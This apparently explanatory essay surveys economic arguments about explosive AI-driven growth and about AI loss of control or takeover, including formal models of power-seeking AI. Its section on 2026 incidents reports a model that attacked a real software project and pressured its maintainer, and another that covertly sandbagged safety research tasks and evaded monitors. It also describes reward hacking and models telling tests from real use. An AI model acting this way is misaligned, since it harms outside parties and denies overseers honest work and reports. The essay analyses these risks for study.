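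The respondents are professionals at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms whom New York Fed staff contacted in September and October. They know more about how AI is financed than most academic economists do, but they are not a sample of the economics profession. They were also more worried in general. The share naming higher long-term interest rates rose from 20 to 48 percent, and the share naming cyberattacks rose from 20 to 43 percent.

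Naming AI as a risk also does not show what respondents expect to go wrong. In 2025 they mainly feared that investors would lose enthusiasm for AI and share prices would fall. By autumn 2026, a respondent could also have meant unpaid debts or AI systems attacking banks, and only some of these dangers depend on AI falling short of expectations.

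## Explosive growth

If AI could do everything that people do, the economy might grow so fast that workers, firms and governments could not keep up. At 30 percent a year, an economy grows as much in three years as it would in 40 years at 2 percent, and someone who spent two years retraining would return to an economy almost 70 percent larger. Many standard growth models produce explosive growth once machines can replace people in all kinds of work, but few economists count this risk among their main worries.

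### What counts as explosive

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if the world's output in one year is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes growth that only restores lost output. An economy that falls from 100 to 50 and climbs back to 90 has grown by 80 percent, but it is still below its earlier peak.

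Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect. Suppose AI doubles an economy's output over ten years and growth then returns to its old rate of 2 percent. People stay twice as rich, but they get richer no faster than before. Growth can also settle at a higher rate, such as 10 percent a year, at which output doubles about every seven years. In the strongest form of explosive growth, the rate itself keeps rising, for example from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent. A fast enough level effect can also push growth past the 30 percent mark for a few years.

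In some models, growth accelerates so much that output becomes infinite on a particular date, known as a singularity. No real economy could do that, so these models must stop being accurate before then. Such predictions are older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

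### The argument

The case for explosive growth rests on four premises:

- AI and robots can do all the work that people do, including research.
- Investors can build more of these machines whenever it pays.
- Research raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines and more research.
- Nothing that production needs stays scarce.

The supply of workers currently limits how fast an economy can grow by reinvesting its profits. A trucking company can use its profits to buy more trucks, but it can't use them to add drivers to the population. If AI can drive, the company can buy both the trucks and the drivers, then use what they earn to buy more. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this makes AI unlike electricity or computers, which changed how people lived but left economic growth per person in rich countries at about 2 percent a year.

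For most of history, growth may have slowly accelerated because more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by the researcher Tom Davidson, who dates the end of this pattern to around 1900, when population growth stopped keeping pace with income. AI workers would bring the pattern back, because the number of workers could again rise with output.

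Adding more machines might be enough for explosive growth, even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker when they wrote. In their model, output then grows by 30 percent a year if people invest about a fifth of it, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates they use, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that machines hardly wear out. If 30 percent of them wore out every year, people would have to invest about 40 percent of output to get the same growth. However, the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in the computing needed in a little over eight years.

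### When feedback speeds up

Whether research leads to ever faster growth depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models and use a standard equation for the growth rate of technology:

g = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher if discoveries get harder quickly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ is about a third of β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, keeping technology growing at the same rate after it has doubled takes eight times as much research (2³ = 8).

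As long as people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the population for long. Now suppose that machines do all the research and much of the production. Output is

Y = A × K^α,

where K is the number of machines and α is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. If people invest a fixed share of output, K eventually grows in line with Y, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting K in place of R in the first equation shows that

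g is proportional to A^(λ/(1 − α) − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, and fades if it is smaller. At α = 0.4, which is close to capital's share of income today, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 1.7 percent more machines. That is too few to offset the growing difficulty of research, so growth slips from 2 to 1.97 percent. At α = 0.95, the same improvement leads to 22 percent more machines, and growth rises from 2 to 2.37 percent. With these values of λ and β, the threshold is α = 2/3. Erdil and Besiroglu get almost the same value, 0.68.

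According to Trammell and Korinek, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that such feedback can be strong enough even if people still do part of the work. Their result requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks.

Automating research alone has a smaller effect. If production still needs people, the number of machines per person rises only in step with technology, and growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Using Bloom's estimate, Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology would grow half as fast as the population in the long run, instead of a third as fast.

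They do expect a large temporary boost. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would allow 640 million AI researchers.

### Whether research can keep up

Bloom's estimate that λ is a third of β is for the whole American economy, and the ratio is very different in some fields. Trammell and Korinek calculate that λ may be about five times β in semiconductors, because the number of chip researchers has grown only a fifth as fast as the performance of chips. λ also appears to be greater than β in AI software. These are the fields in which AI research most directly improves AI. But chip designers also benefited from discoveries in other industries, so their own research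 was probably less productive than the ratio implies.

AI might also change the exponents. A company can copy its best AI researcher a million times, whereas a country that trains more human researchers has to accept less talented ones. Allowing for that decline raises the ratio of λ to β from a third to about three-fifths, according to research that Trammell and Korinek cite. The ratio is still below 1, so this change by itself would not make automated research explosive.

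Some research takes time however many researchers there are. A five-year clinical trial lasts five years even if ten million AI systems are available to analyze the results. AI may also need to learn from how factories and hospitals work in practice, in which case its progress would depend on the size of the economy and not just on the supply of chips.

Very fast progress could discourage investment too. A company that spends $1 billion on a new drug needs several years of sales to earn the money back, and it won't spend it if a rival's AI is likely to produce a better drug within months. In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, this keeps growth from accelerating even though the technology would allow it. Governments could address this by paying for research themselves or granting longer monopolies, although longer monopolies would worsen market concentration.

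### Slow automation, regulation and natural limits

Machines may take over some kinds of work long after others. Even a ten-thousandfold increase in output, spread over 80 years, would average only 12 percent growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections to explosive growth, especially for robots that must work in any home or on any building site. But they doubt that more than 30 to 40 years could pass between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and the automation of all work.

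Companies that can't trust their AI might also have to keep people in charge of it. If people had to do a quarter of all tasks for this reason, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third, output could still rise eightfold. Over 20 years, that would be growth of 11 percent a year, which is far above normal but not explosive.

Regulation could have the same effect, for example by requiring a human judge in every court and a human doctor at every bedside. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would be unlikely to last, because the gains from breaking them would be so large and training AI keeps getting cheaper. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government gave up in the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep its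 machines from other countries and never stopped its own factories from using them. A rule that protects doctors or judges at home has the support of an organized profession and is much harder to evade by smuggling.

Natural limits to growth exist, but the economy is far from them. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, so output could grow 67-fold even if it needed land in fixed proportion. At 30 percent growth a year, output would reach that limit in 16 years, so land could end an explosion within a generation but could not prevent one from starting.

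A milder shortage of land would slow growth from the beginning. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work, and land and other natural resources always receive 5 percent of income. If technology improves at a constant rate, output grows 20 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.05). Technology improving by 1 percent a year would therefore produce steady growth of 20 percent a year, which is very fast but below the threshold for explosive growth.

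Factories and power plants also take time to build. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years, so explosive growth would require roughly twice the fastest pace on record for a large country. Erdil and Besiroglu don't find that pace implausible if AI helps with the building. But China mostly installed equipment that richer countries had already invented, while an economy growing that fast at the technological frontier would also have to design the equipment.

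Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections in all, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the odds of it at only about even, since a single correct objection would be enough. If five objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 56 percent. (The real figure would be lower, because the objections tend to be right or wrong together.)

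Their estimate is unclear because they state it in two ways. They first give about even odds that AI will automate most work and cause explosive growth by 2100. Later they give the same odds on the condition that AI able to do nearly all work arrives this century. If such AI had an 80 percent chance of arriving, the second version would put the overall chance of explosive growth at about 40 percent.

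### Bottlenecks and the pace of automation

Economists' most common objection is that bottlenecks would limit growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In another example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he notes that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

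The size of this effect is easy to calculate for an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose that an economy has ten equally important tasks and that x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each. Output is then

Y = 10 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀).

If every x is 1, output is 1. If machines then make nine of the ten tasks free and unlimited, nine of the fractions fall to zero and output rises to 10 ÷ 1 = 10. It can't go higher while the last task stays at 1. But if all the workers from the other nine tasks move to the last one and are equally good at it, x₁₀ rises to 10 and output becomes 10 ÷ (1/10) = 100.

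An accountant can't become a nurse overnight, so the true figure would be between 10 and 100. The table shows how much growth automation would add per year on average, depending on how long it took.

| | Total rise | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor in the last task unchanged | 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 2.3% |
| All freed workers move to it | 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 4.7% |

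The same bottleneck is compatible with both explosive growth and growth that looks fairly ordinary. Over 100 years, even a hundredfold increase adds less than 5 percent a year.

Growth would be uneven, however. If machines took over tasks at a steady pace for 20 years and no workers moved, growth would start at about 5 percent and reach 45 percent in the final year, because each newly automated task removes a larger share of the remaining limits on output. Growth would then stop abruptly. If the same process took 100 years, growth would peak at 9 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow growth early in automation doesn't rule out an explosion at the end.

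The elasticity matters just as much. At 0.3, the tenfold rise becomes 2.7-fold and the hundredfold rise becomes 27-fold. At 0.7, the same rises become more than 200-fold and 2,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labor, not how easily one task makes up for a shortage of another.

### From 2.5 percent growth to a singularity in six years

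Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, choose an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate that, with nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI did all office and other mental work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. If the displaced office workers doubled the supply of manual labor, the gain by the same formula would be nearly 50 percent.

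Jones and Tonetti's main model adds a feedback loop in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this speeds up both production and research. To set the strength of the loop, they estimate how much faster machines have improved than people. The difference is 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business as a whole and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

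If machines keep improving at the pace of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. For 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes if machines take over the last tasks, and otherwise falls toward 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve.

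In one simulation, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Economic growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the recent American average of 2.4 percent, so its dates are probably too early even if its logic is right.

The slow version is closer to an explosion than it appears from these numbers. Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback with a single number, and growth is explosive when that number is above 1. They estimate 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. The history behind these estimates is also uncertain, because they had ChatGPT judge when machines took over each task on a long list. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT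 reported, the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to different views about bottlenecks. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's reasoning sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for.

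*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the blogger's view. In the paper's model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better software can speed up chip design and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research tasks in other fields.

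Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't change that result as long as machines take over tasks fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak links are gone, so the disagreement is largely about how soon that will happen. The average pace of automation since 1950 is a poor guide if AI research has begun to speed itself up, but it is also hard to predict from recent trends in AI how quickly robots will learn physical tasks such as rewiring a house.

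The six-year figure might also make the feedback in software seem more certain than it is. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that this feedback alone could keep AI progress accelerating. It gives higher odds for feedback through better chip technology (65 percent) and through producing more chips (80 percent), but these depend on factories, which take longer to build than software takes to copy. All three figures are for AI progress, not GDP.

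### Signs of acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching singularity. If machines were about to drive growth by themselves, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising toward 100 percent, among other signs. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

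Capital's share has risen from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, by the figures Jones and Tonetti use. But market power can also raise it, and productivity growth has not clearly taken off. The tests may also give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy heading for an explosion spends 75 years looking almost exactly like one heading for stagnation. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that a singularity has not already begun, but only weak evidence against one that depends on AI that doesn't exist yet.

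*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, checks the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 prediction that information technology would push American growth above 3.5 percent a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. By the post's estimate, a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would now be strong evidence that the old trend had ended, but one at 5 percent would not. American growth of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 is well within the normal range.

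Acceleration could show up inside AI companies before it shows up in GDP. Davidson and colleagues note that these companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. One of them might find, for example, that its models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's help.

Such a finding would strongly support the premise that AI can speed up research, at least research on AI, but it wouldn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. A company that gives all its researchers better AI tools may double its pace once and then continue at the new pace. An explosion would require the improved models to speed up the research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. To distinguish a one-time gain from an explosion, the company would need several such measurements over time and a way to separate the effect of AI's help from that of its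 growing supply of chips.

Such a doubling would matter to the wider economy mainly because it could bring automation forward. If it cut the 20 years in the bottleneck example to ten, the tenfold rise would mean growth of 26 percent a year instead of 12. But hospitals and construction firms would also have to adopt AI and robots twice as fast, and a measurement inside an AI company can't show whether they will. A model can also improve quickly at programming problems with a clear right answer but slowly at managing a building site.

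### The Dallas Fed's chart

Derr and Wynne (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charted four possible paths for American GDP per person until 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. One continues the trend of 1.9 percent growth a year since 1870. In another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which makes each person a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. A third path rises toward infinity, and the fourth, labeled extinction, drops to zero.

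Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that the two economists saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. The modest path is also cautious, since it uses the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that put AI's contribution at 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, with a median of 1.5.

Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the chart's extreme lines come from no model or data. That is true of how the chart was made, though growth models do produce a line that shoots upward. A lack of past evidence is also a poor reason to dismiss the extremes, because no economy has ever had machines that could do all its work. The chart has a more serious gap, which is that it gives no probabilities.

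Most economists still treat explosive growth much as it appears in the chart, as a possibility to mention but not to plan for. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, even if AI advances rapidly. Bottlenecks are the best argument for this view, but they offer no similar protection against harm. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and speed up its dangers. Faster growth requires machines to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, but someone who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology lab has to damage only one.

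## Loss of control and AI takeover

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wants, and people can't reliably stop or correct it. This differs from misuse, such as using AI to break into a virology lab, where the user intends the harm. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over society against human wishes. A company can briefly lose control of one system without this happening.

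### Models in which people always own the machines

In most economic models neither event can happen, because the models treat AI as something people own and use. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that economists have largely treated AI as a tool for production. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes the usual convention, in which people supply labor and have preferences, while machines supply capital services and follow a technology, a formula that turns inputs into output. In the earlier formula for capital and labor, for example, K can rise a thousandfold, but it is still only an amount of equipment, and its owner receives whatever it earns.

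A model built like this forecasts what would happen if people stayed in control, so it can't count as evidence against takeover. Similarly, a model of banking in which every borrower repays can't show that defaults are rare. The AI model's predictions for wages and growth would be the same whether the real chance of takeover were zero or 50 percent, because nothing in its equations depends on that chance.

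Growiec and colleagues state that their analysis of taxes and basic capital assumes people avoid an AI takeover, but they first describe what might happen otherwise. Companies might let AI systems manage their own earnings, perhaps under pressure from competitors, and an AI economy would then accumulate capital alongside the human one. Suppose people own 100 units of capital that grow 3 percent a year, and AI systems own one unit that grows 30 percent a year. The AI systems would own half of all capital after 20 years and 99 percent after 40.

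People would still own three times as much as at the start, provided the AI systems respected their property. But the two economies would need the same land, energy and minerals, and sufficiently capable AI might take them. Historically, powerful groups have often not respected the property of much weaker ones. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

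### Cowen's demand for a formal model

Tyler Cowen of George Mason University doubts that anyone has made a proper scientific case that the risk is high. *Where's the foom?* quotes his request for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with "a formal model or calibration of some sort". Cowen complains that people have discussed the danger for about 20 years, mostly in long online essays that pile one argument on another. A formal model would let critics see and test each assumption.

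A mathematical model of AI existential risk would be useful, but *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* questions whether data could test such a model in advance. Ten million years ago, nobody could have shown from data that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The threat came from the ability to make weapons, which had not yet appeared.

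Economists have also written more formal models than Cowen's complaint suggests. Hadfield and Koh describe one by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves unusually fast, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Like the reassuring models, this one includes no estimate of how likely its outcome is.

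Cowen has also argued that the future of AI is radically uncertain. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. Any single detailed story of takeover is improbable, as are most detailed stories about the future, but a takeover could happen in many ways.

### Gans's AI that holds back

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, offers a formal model. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that is programmed only to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them.

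The model describes a "jungle" in which the strong take from the weak. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0 and can use resources to become stronger. It keeps gaining strength as long as the next person it could rob owns more than the resources needed to overpower them. Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly along the scale, and reaching strength s requires 30s² units. Even near the top of the scale, the AI gains 100 units for every 60 it uses, so it takes everything. If reaching strength s requires 80s² units instead, the AI stops at 0.625, and the people stronger than that keep their 37.5 units.

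Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. The paperclip AI therefore has the same problem as the people who built it. A power-seeking helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. For this reason, the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on research AIs, which can't seize anything, and it has to trade for whatever it needs.

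Gans identifies the argument's main weakness, which is that a single AI might be able to improve itself and keep its original goal. It would then need no helper that might threaten it, and the risk of takeover would return. Gans called the argument preliminary in a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), and presents the paper more as a set of conditions for some reassurance than as a call for complacency.

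Gans's result holds only if a power-seeking helper is almost certain to rebel against the AI that switches it on. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can make 10 tons by trading, 1,000 tons if the helper obeys, and none if it rebels. The AI should switch the helper on whenever the chance of obedience is above 1 percent. Developers may also build the power-seeking AI themselves, because they misjudge the danger or fear a rival.

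Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants the pessimists more. The AI cares nothing for people and can take whatever it likes. Suppose taking everything brings it 100 this year but only 10 a year afterward, because people stop producing much, while a moderate tax brings in 40 every year. If the AI values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers the tax when

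δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

or when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. The worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, can't flee to a rival AI, and face an AI that cares little about the future. Thompson therefore warns that designing AI to be short-sighted, which some safety researchers favor, could backfire.

This result depends on people being worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. If the AI could earn 60 a year by giving those resources to machines, it would never accept 40 a year in tax instead, however patient it was. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, but Korinek told AEI that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living. An AI that taxes humanity forever has still taken over, so Thompson's argument is mainly against extinction.

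### Hanson's comparison with companies

Robin Hanson, also of George Mason, argues that people already live with powerful agents they only partly control. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he calls large organizations "super-intelligences" compared with any individual. Their leaders take more for themselves than owners and customers would like, but competition and law keep the losses tolerable.

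AI might make these losses two to four times as large, which Hanson thinks a fast-growing economy could bear. Suppose total income is 100 and leaders now keep 5 percent of it. If AI raised their share to 20 percent and made the economy ten times larger, everyone else's income would still rise from 95 to 800.

The argument depends on each AI venture staying small compared with the world economy. Hanson finds it far-fetched that one venture would suddenly outgrow all the others combined, since even the biggest innovations in history spread across large regions. A transition lasting about a decade would leave time for ordinary testing to reveal systems with the wrong goals. Hanson thinks people learn to control things by using them, and that someone in the year 1500 could have done little to prepare for 20th-century organizations. Slowing AI out of fear could stop progress altogether, as Hanson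 believes happened with nuclear power.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to this reliance on past trends. The comparison with companies is also flawed because companies consist of people. An executive who plans a fraud needs accountants, and any of them can refuse or call the police. A company staffed by copies of one AI might have nobody who would do either. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* adds that liability works only if AI systems stay within the legal order. If AI disabled the courts, they could no longer fine a robot's manufacturer.

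Competition may also fail to keep AI systems in check. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which pricing algorithms independently learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Competition can even cause loss of control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people hand decisions to AI to cut costs and gain market share. A takeover could then happen gradually across thousands of firms, each as small as Hanson expects.

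The legal part of Hanson's case is stronger while AI depends on resources that people control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities through which AI agents would hold resources such as computing power, so that courts could influence an agent by threatening to take its resources away. The threat would work if the agent recognized that it can't reach its goal without computing power, even if it didn't fear punishment. The approach suits today's agents well but would fail against one that could get computing power elsewhere.

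### Acemoglu's Corporation X

Daron Acemoglu's main objection to worries about AI is that they focus on the wrong risk. An article quoted by MIT News calls AI one of the gravest threats humanity has ever faced, but not mainly because superintelligent machines might rule over people. In June 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that only about 20 percent of the discussion of AI was intellectually serious.

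The fullest version of the argument is Acemoglu's essay *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He imagines that AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks arrives in 2040. In 2039 AI would already be extremely capable, and people would still control it, perhaps through a single "Corporation X". That company could destroy democracy deliberately, or accidentally while enriching its shareholders. Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this and might make it easier. A rival Corporation Y wouldn't help either, since competition could make both more ruthless, the reverse of Hanson's view. Acemoglu concludes that society needs stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and that talk of superintelligence is partly hype that attracts investment.

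The argument shows that obedient AI can be dangerous, but a danger in 2039 doesn't reduce the one in 2040. Alexander made this point about an earlier article by Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, comparing its reasoning to dismissing future famines from climate change because hurricanes are already getting worse. The argument also lacks evidence that attention to superintelligence reduces attention to present harms. Some remedies would address both dangers, since a regulator that can inspect Corporation X's systems can look for abuse by its managers and disobedience by its AI.

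In the essay, Acemoglu assumes that AI stays non-autonomous until the critical date, and adds that if it starts acting by itself sooner, that day becomes the critical date. This detail has become more important since 2024, because by 2026 AI agents were working for hours without supervision. They were not superintelligent, but it was no longer safe to assume that an AI's owner decides everything it does.

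### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Other economists treat disobedient AI as a familiar principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose goals differ and whose actions are hard to observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior in training, to an employment contract. No contract can cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything and courts can't verify everything. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect them by going in circles instead of finishing the race.

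On this view, misalignment is routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for it, and they can draw on contract theory to do so. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of everything that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, developers may need to reward a self-driving car less for speed if they can't reliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers.

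People also rely on rules that their contracts leave out. A worker paid to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom supply the missing rule. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that reliable alignment requires AI that can consult such outside norms. They are more tentative about AI that resists changes to its rewards or avoids shutdown. One idea is to treat an AI's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of good alignment, but the AI could limit its questions to matters on which it already agrees with people.

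*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls for researchers to use these economic tools on current AI agents. But the tools have limits. An employer can dismiss a dishonest worker because courts and police will enforce the decision. Gans thinks the usual remedies can't eliminate large risks from a powerful agent, and Thompson notes that nobody could enforce a contract against a superintelligence.

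Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether prices could restrain weaker AI. Firms give computing capacity to an AI agent, which can divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score. It diverts an amount b at which

m × π = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b).

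Here π is the profit from another unit of useful computing, m is the fraction of profits that people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster, and ψ and b₀ describe the appeal of the unauthorized task. If ψ and b₀ are both 10, π is 0.5 and there is no risk of disaster (m = 1), the agent diverts 10 units.

Price changes limit diversion. When there is less useful computing, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful computing earns more. If π rises to 0.6, the agent diverts only 6.7 units. But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely. A 20 percent chance of losing half of all output lowers m to 0.9, and at the original π the agent then diverts 12.2 units, because a disaster would cut profits but not test scores. An economy can therefore end up with either little diversion or a lot.

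Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates produced only the outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, given what the estimates were about. The firms in Pinter's model also always belong to people, so it covers loss of control but not takeover.

Korinek has gone further in dropping that assumption. The 2018 slides describe both people and machines as entities that use resources, supply services and multiply at rates that depend on what they receive. Pinter also credits Korinek and Avital Balwit with distinguishing AI that is aligned with its operator from AI that is aligned with society. A trading system that manipulates a market for its owner is aligned only with the operator. The owner has a strong incentive to fix an AI that steals from the firm but little incentive to fix one that harms strangers, so an externality would remain even if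 the AI obeyed its operator perfectly.

### Misbehaving models in 2026

Recent incidents provide some evidence about these arguments. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test it had run in July with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards. It sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In reruns, the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real outsider, even though it often described such attacks as harmful when asked separately.

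*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, found that GPT-6 Astra did less on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the first case and about 16 percent in the second. The model didn't disclose this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Economists would call this hidden action, as when an employee works slowly while the manager is away. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

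Both cases contradict the assumption that a developer's own AI will do what the developer wants. They also weaken the case for Hanson's confidence in testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

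On the other hand, people noticed both problems, studied them and published the results, which is how Hanson expects society to learn. Neither model came close to lasting control over anything. GPT-6 Astra's behavior doesn't look like a search for power, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI would hold back as Gans predicts. The incidents give Cowen some data, but the rate of small failures is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a takeover, which would also require AI that can defeat human attempts to correct it.

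### Unlikely, or someone else's subject

Hanson thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that the world seemed highly unlikely to be on the path to human-level AI, and he considers misuse by people more urgent in any case. Cowen wants stronger evidence of the risk. Gans describes conditions under which a takeover would not happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Only some of these positions are low estimates of the risk.

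Many other economists leave takeover out without taking a position on it. Whether training gives an AI hidden goals is a question for computer scientists, and an economist can reasonably decline to answer it. Even economists who omit takeover deliberately don't necessarily consider the risk low. Growiec and colleagues exclude it from their policy analysis but describe it as an existential risk, and their grant was for a project on whether advanced AI would bring extinction or plenty.

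Counting silence as a low estimate can distort the ranking. If three of ten economists put the chance of takeover at 1 percent and seven have no opinion, treating the seven as zeros gives an average of 0.3 percent, which none of them believes. Economists who consider the question outside their expertise could use the estimates of people who study it. If they instead leave takeover off their list of risks, they in effect estimate its chance at zero.

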